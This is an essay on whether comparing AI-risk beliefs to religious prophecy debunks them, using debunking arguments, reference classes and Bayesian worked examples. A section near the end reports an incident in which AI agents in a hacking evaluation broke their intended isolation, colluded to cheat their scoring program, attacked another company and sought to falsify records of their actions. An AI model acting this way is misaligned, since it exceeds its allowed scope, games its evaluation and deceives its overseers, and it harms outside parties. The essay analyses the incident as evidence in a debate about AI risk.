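The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false by where it came from. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan said that a family goddess, Namagiri, showed him formulas in his dreams. Other mathematicians later proved most of his results, and their proofs hold wherever the formulas came from. Sigmund Freud made a similar distinction in *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), his attack on religion. He defined an illusion as a belief that people hold because they wish it were true, and he pointed out that such a belief can still be correct. His example was a middle-class girl who imagines that a prince will marry her, which has occasionally happened.

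The origin of a belief can matter to whether someone should keep it. Suppose a man looks at a clock, reads ten past four, and then learns that the clock stopped yesterday. It may still be ten past four, but he has lost his reason for thinking so, because the clock would have shown the same time whatever the hour. Philosophers call an argument that challenges a belief in this way a debunking argument. In Guy Kahane's analysis, it needs two premises: that a certain process explains why someone holds the belief, and that the process doesn't track the truth. If both hold, the belief is unjustified until the person finds another reason for it.

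The appeal of salvation or doom would be an unreliable basis for beliefs about AI, but the historical and literary comparisons don't show that people hold those beliefs because of it. How believers respond to new information would be better evidence of why they believe. Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, and that he no longer thought so. The *AI 2027* group has moved its dates both later and earlier as evidence came in. Someone who predicted the singularity within ten years in 1999, 2009 and 2019, always with the same confidence, seems much less responsive to evidence.

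A debunker can be right about why one person holds a belief and wrong about why another person does. Religious appeal might fully explain why a lonely student believes AI will end the world, while a researcher believes it because of experiments she has run. Explaining the student's belief doesn't undermine the researcher's. A respectable origin doesn't justify a belief either, as Blumenberg said in defending the modern age.

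Cegłowski could reply that nearly everyone thinks they are the researcher. He raises many objections to the arguments, but he offers the outside view to people who still find them persuasive. MIRI accepts that looking like a crank is some evidence against a person's claim, but holds that good arguments make appearance unimportant. On this view, someone who has heard the case for a UFO landing or for advanced AI no longer needs to judge it by how its proponents look. That is right for people who can tell whether the arguments are good, but those who can't reliably tell should still give appearance some weight, because a skilful speaker can make a bad case sound as convincing as a good one. Most people who hear about superintelligence probably can't reliably judge at least some of the technical points.

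### True claims would sound apocalyptic too

Suppose a machine will probably kill everyone within twenty years. Someone who discovered this would have to say that the end is near for all of humanity and that people must act at once, and would also need money. If AI were instead going to cure most diseases, an accurate forecaster would have to promise an end to much human suffering. In both cases the claim resembles prophecy because of its content, so a true forecast is almost as likely to resemble prophecy as a false one.

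MIRI notes that an accurate forecast at the start of the Industrial Revolution would have included at least a few extreme-sounding predictions. A pamphlet from 1750 would have read like the Book of Revelation if it had predicted that most parents would one day expect never to bury a child, that people would cross the Atlantic in an afternoon, and that one bomb could burn a city.

This reply covers only the features that people warning of a real danger would have to show. A real danger doesn't require them to speak in unison, treat one teacher as infallible or refuse to say what would prove them wrong. Those features are presumably more common among people who are mistaken, so they are stronger evidence against the claims. Cegłowski describes one such feature when he says that more outlandish ideas earn more credibility among enthusiasts for AI risk. If he is right about that, enthusiasts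 would drift towards extreme conclusions whatever the evidence. His complaints about urgency and fundraising are much weaker, because people who want a higher sea wall also say that time is short and ask for money.

### Which past cases count?

The argument from past failures depends on reference-class forecasting, which means predicting how a case will turn out from the outcomes of similar cases, setting aside its particular details. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended it because people planning a project usually expect it to go better than earlier ones did. A builder who has fitted forty kitchens can often best predict how the next one will go by using the average of those forty.

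Superintelligence has no obvious reference class, or set of similar past cases from which to estimate its risk, and the choice of class can greatly change the estimate. Suppose one historian lists 200 prophecies about the end of the world, all false, and another lists 30 warnings that a new technology would do serious harm, of which 12 came true. Laplace's rule estimates the chance that the next prediction will come true by adding one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, then dividing the first total by the second. This gives 1 in 202, or about 0.5 per cent, for the next prophecy and 13 in 32, or about 41 per cent, for the next warning. Real lists would also give different estimates, and Laplace's rule doesn't help in choosing between them.

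Neither the list of prophets nor the list of harmful technologies fits AI well. Most of the prophets relied on revelation, which AI researchers don't, and most harmful technologies, such as leaded petrol, never threatened to kill everyone. A third historian could list only claims that a technology would end humanity. He would find no correct predictions, however great the danger had been, because nobody would have survived to record one. Dorothy Martin's failed prediction can't be explained this way, since many people would have survived to see the flying saucers she predicted.

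Alexander responds to a cruder version on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He often meets people who argue that fears about AI will come to nothing because earlier fears, about overpopulation or even coffee, did. He answers that people worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the painkiller OxyContin. He argues that false alarms are a useful guide only if they are more common than ignored dangers, and he doubts that anyone has shown this. He also admits that his own side makes the same mistake. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had enjoyed the story, but he accepts that one sceptic's error is almost no evidence that the next sceptic is wrong.

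In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complains that people use the phrase "outside view" to stop a debate, which he thinks only very strong evidence, such as a series of replicated experiments, could justify. Kokotajlo writes in *Taboo “Outside View”* that he once wanted people to use the outside view far more, but he now recommends dropping the phrase because people apply it to so many different ways of reasoning. Both men have a motive to object, since their beliefs look less credible when critics compare them with failed prophecies. Still, a critic who relies on a track record should be able to say which cases are in it and why they belong together.

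### What radium drinkers knew about radioactivity

In the 1920s an American company sold Radithor, a tonic made of radium dissolved in water. Eben Byers, a rich industrialist, drank well over a thousand bottles and recommended it to his friends. He lost most of his jaw and died in 1932. In the 1950s, Ford exhibited a scale model of the Nucleon, a car meant to run on a small nuclear reactor behind the seats. Other people became convinced that every nuclear power station would end in disaster.

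These beliefs were foolish, and some of the people who held them behaved much like cult members. But radioactivity was real, reactors and bombs worked, and reactors remained too heavy for cars. Nobody could have learned any of this by studying Radithor's customers. Similarly, the Zizians' violence and the Church of Molt's scriptures are poor evidence about what a future AI could do.

The analogy doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, because phrenology and alchemy had foolish enthusiasts too. Physicists had also been measuring radioactivity for a quarter of a century by the 1920s, whereas nobody has a superintelligence to measure. Byers's story does show that enthusiasm can make testimony unreliable. His friends would have been unwise to treat his recommendation as evidence about the tonic, since he wanted so much to believe in it.

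### One charge against two opposite beliefs

Andreessen calls people who fear AI an apocalypse cult, while Torres and Becker apply the comparison both to them and to people who expect AI to bring paradise. Torres and Becker are at least consistent, because if religious appeal is a reason to distrust the claim that AI will kill everyone, it is also a reason to distrust the claim that AI will abolish disease and make everyone rich. Andreessen can't consistently use it to dismiss the danger while asking people to trust his own optimism.

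Belief in AI salvation and belief in AI doom could both be wrong, because they share the premise that AI will become enormously powerful. A critic who compares them to religion may be disputing that premise. Narayanan and Kapoor, who call AI a normal technology, reject it without relying on the comparison. They argue that companies and institutions adopt inventions slowly, which is the kind of evidence that could show the premise to be false. Without such evidence, distrusting both extremes doesn't make the moderate view right.

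The moderate view is also appealing, because it lets people keep their plans and spares them from worrying about something they can't control. Alexander observes that for every bias towards panic, someone can propose an opposite bias towards ignoring danger. Anyone who tries to debunk a belief by pointing to the comfort it brings should also check whether disbelief is even more comforting.

### An example with numbers

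Bayes's rule can be used to work out how much the resemblance to religion should change the probability of a claim about AI risk. The change depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the resemblance if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, and a ratio below 1 makes it less probable.

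Suppose a woman thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century, and then learns how closely this claim resembles religious prophecy. She thinks a true claim of this kind would have a 90 per cent chance of resembling prophecy. A false one would be slightly more likely to, at 95 per cent, perhaps because people sometimes invent such claims to meet a religious need. Out of 1,000 claims like this, 50 would be true and 45 of those would resemble prophecy, while 950 would be false and about 902 of those would. True claims would therefore make up 45 of the roughly 947 that resemble prophecy, or 4.7 per cent, so the resemblance lowers her estimate by only about 0.3 percentage points.

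Next she hears that a well-informed group endorses the claim. She thinks the group would be 60 per cent likely to endorse it if it were true and 20 per cent likely if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If she starts again from 5 per cent, the endorsement raises her estimate to 13.6 per cent.

But the claim's religious appeal may have helped to persuade the group. If people like these would endorse such a claim 40 per cent of the time even when it was false, the ratio falls to 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. Her estimate then rises only to 7.3 per cent.

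| What she learns | Likelihood ratio | Her estimate, starting from 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| The claim resembles religious prophecy | 0.95 | 4.7 per cent |
| Well-informed people endorse it | 3 | 13.6 per cent |
| The same people endorse it, but its religious appeal partly explains why | 1.5 | 7.3 per cent |
| An experiment that anyone can repeat supports it | 10 | 34.5 per cent |

The resemblance therefore weakens testimony much more than it weakens direct evidence. If an experiment is ten times as likely to give a certain result when the claim is true than when it is false, that result raises her estimate to 34.5 per cent, or 33.3 per cent if she also makes the small deduction for the resemblance. The experimenter's hopes and fears don't matter as long as strangers can repeat the work and get the same result.

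A critic could instead assume that only 30 per cent of true claims of this kind would look religious, in which case the resemblance alone would lower the estimate from 5 per cent to 1.6 per cent. But the critic would then have to explain how someone could correctly predict human extinction without sounding apocalyptic, and why most true predictions would avoid sounding that way.

The woman can also count the same evidence twice, if she chose 5 per cent because so many prophecies have failed and then lowers it again for the resemblance. Believers make the opposite mistake when they treat every endorsement as separate evidence. Ten independent endorsements, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would together have a ratio of about 58 and raise 5 per cent to 75 per cent, but endorsements from ten people who met on the same forum and read the same essays may be worth little more than one.

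Religious appeal affects some witnesses more than others. Someone who finds apocalyptic talk embarrassing, and expects colleagues to laugh, has a reason to keep quiet unless the evidence seems strong, so her endorsement might justify a ratio above 3. It therefore matters whether a particular scientist was drawn to the idea or came to it reluctantly. That makes the field studies and surveys of believers useful, even though they can't test the forecast.

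### Direct evidence in late 2026

Cegłowski said in 2016 that "AI risk is string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about but impossible to test by experiment with the technology of the time. Much of it still can't be tested, but researchers can now study AI agents that do things their developers didn't want.

The clearest case is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, exchanged more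 than 70,000 messages and files, and organised projects to cheat the program that scored them. About 700 joined the attack, although they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions.

This supports part of the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Training had produced systems that pursued a good score by means nobody had approved, and together they achieved things that none could have done alone. It also weakens Cegłowski's joking argument that an AI on a server would be as helpless as Stephen Hawking, who for all his brilliance couldn't talk his cat into a carrier. The agents had no bodies either, yet they attacked another company. Cegłowski's doubt that people who can't build a secure webcam could control a superintelligence has held up better, since OpenAI failed to keep its agents apart. He meant this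 as a reason to doubt the whole project of making superintelligence safe, but it is also a reason to worry about anyone who builds one.

The incident was far less serious than human extinction. Wijk and colleagues think the agents' main goal was to find out how the scoring program worked. There is no sign that the agents aimed to harm people or take over the world, and most of the agents OpenAI launched never joined the message board. The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say these agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say the report discloses any removal of information important to their conclusions.

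A critic might add that METR and Redwood belong to the community that fears AI. This mainly affects how far readers should trust their interpretation of why the agents acted as they did. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack itself before they began investigating, and OpenAI published its own account despite a strong incentive to play the attack down.

The evidence on an intelligence explosion points the other way for now. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model how better AI could speed up the research that produces still better AI. Whether progress accelerates depends on elasticities, each of which measures the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Multiplying the elasticities around a feedback loop shows whether the loop sustains itself.

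Suppose a 1 per cent improvement in AI raises research output by 0.5 per cent, and each 1 per cent of extra research improves AI by 0.8 per cent. Multiplying 0.5 by 0.8 gives 0.4, so the first improvement leads to another of 0.4 per cent, then one of 0.16 per cent, and so on, with the total levelling off at about 1.7 per cent. If the product were above 1, each improvement would be bigger than the last. The product measures the step in Good's argument where each improvement has to make at least one more possible.

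In what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation from existing data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger. They also say AI may get better at the benchmarks for AI research without getting better at most economically valuable work, in which case even a strong loop might change the wider world less than Good expected.

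In a note published by METR (2026), two of the economists explain that they studied the question because they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to improve faster. METR therefore employs people who produced evidence on both sides. Wijk and Cotra investigated the attack, and Cunningham led the work on feedback loops. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people in this field accept only what confirms their fears, although one organisation is a small sample.

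Statements by AI companies are a different kind of evidence. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how the company's engineers moved from asking chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write whole files. It also warns that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, the risk of people losing control over them might grow. Outsiders could in principle check the account of the engineers' work. The warning is closer to the endorsement in the example with numbers, and the company's commercial interest is a reason to discount it, as is any religious appeal.

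None of this evidence settles whether AI will kill everyone. The attack makes it more likely that powerful systems will do dangerous things their makers didn't intend, and the economists' estimate makes a sudden leap in the near future somewhat less likely. Comparing the singularity to the Rapture doesn't make either piece of evidence stronger or weaker.

### A reason to check

Critics can still use the resemblance to religion to decide where to look for mistakes. A tax inspector may audit a restaurant because businesses that take a lot of cash often under-report their income, but she can't fine the owner until she finds something wrong in the books. Even MIRI agrees that people should worry about ideas that play to their biases. It adds that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that the way to tell them apart is to look at the arguments and the results.

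Someone who fears AI, or hopes for a great deal from it, could write down which of her reasons she has checked and which she accepted because people she admires believe them. Religious appeal is most likely to have distorted the second list. She could also ask a competent person who finds the subject boring to go through the argument and mark the step he trusts least. And she could decide in advance which results would lower her estimate, such as a new calculation showing that the feedback loops had stopped strengthening, or several years in which more capable agents stayed within the tasks people gave them.

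A critic who thinks the danger is imaginary should likewise be able to say, preferably before the next incident, what the agents at OpenAI would have had to do to change his mind.
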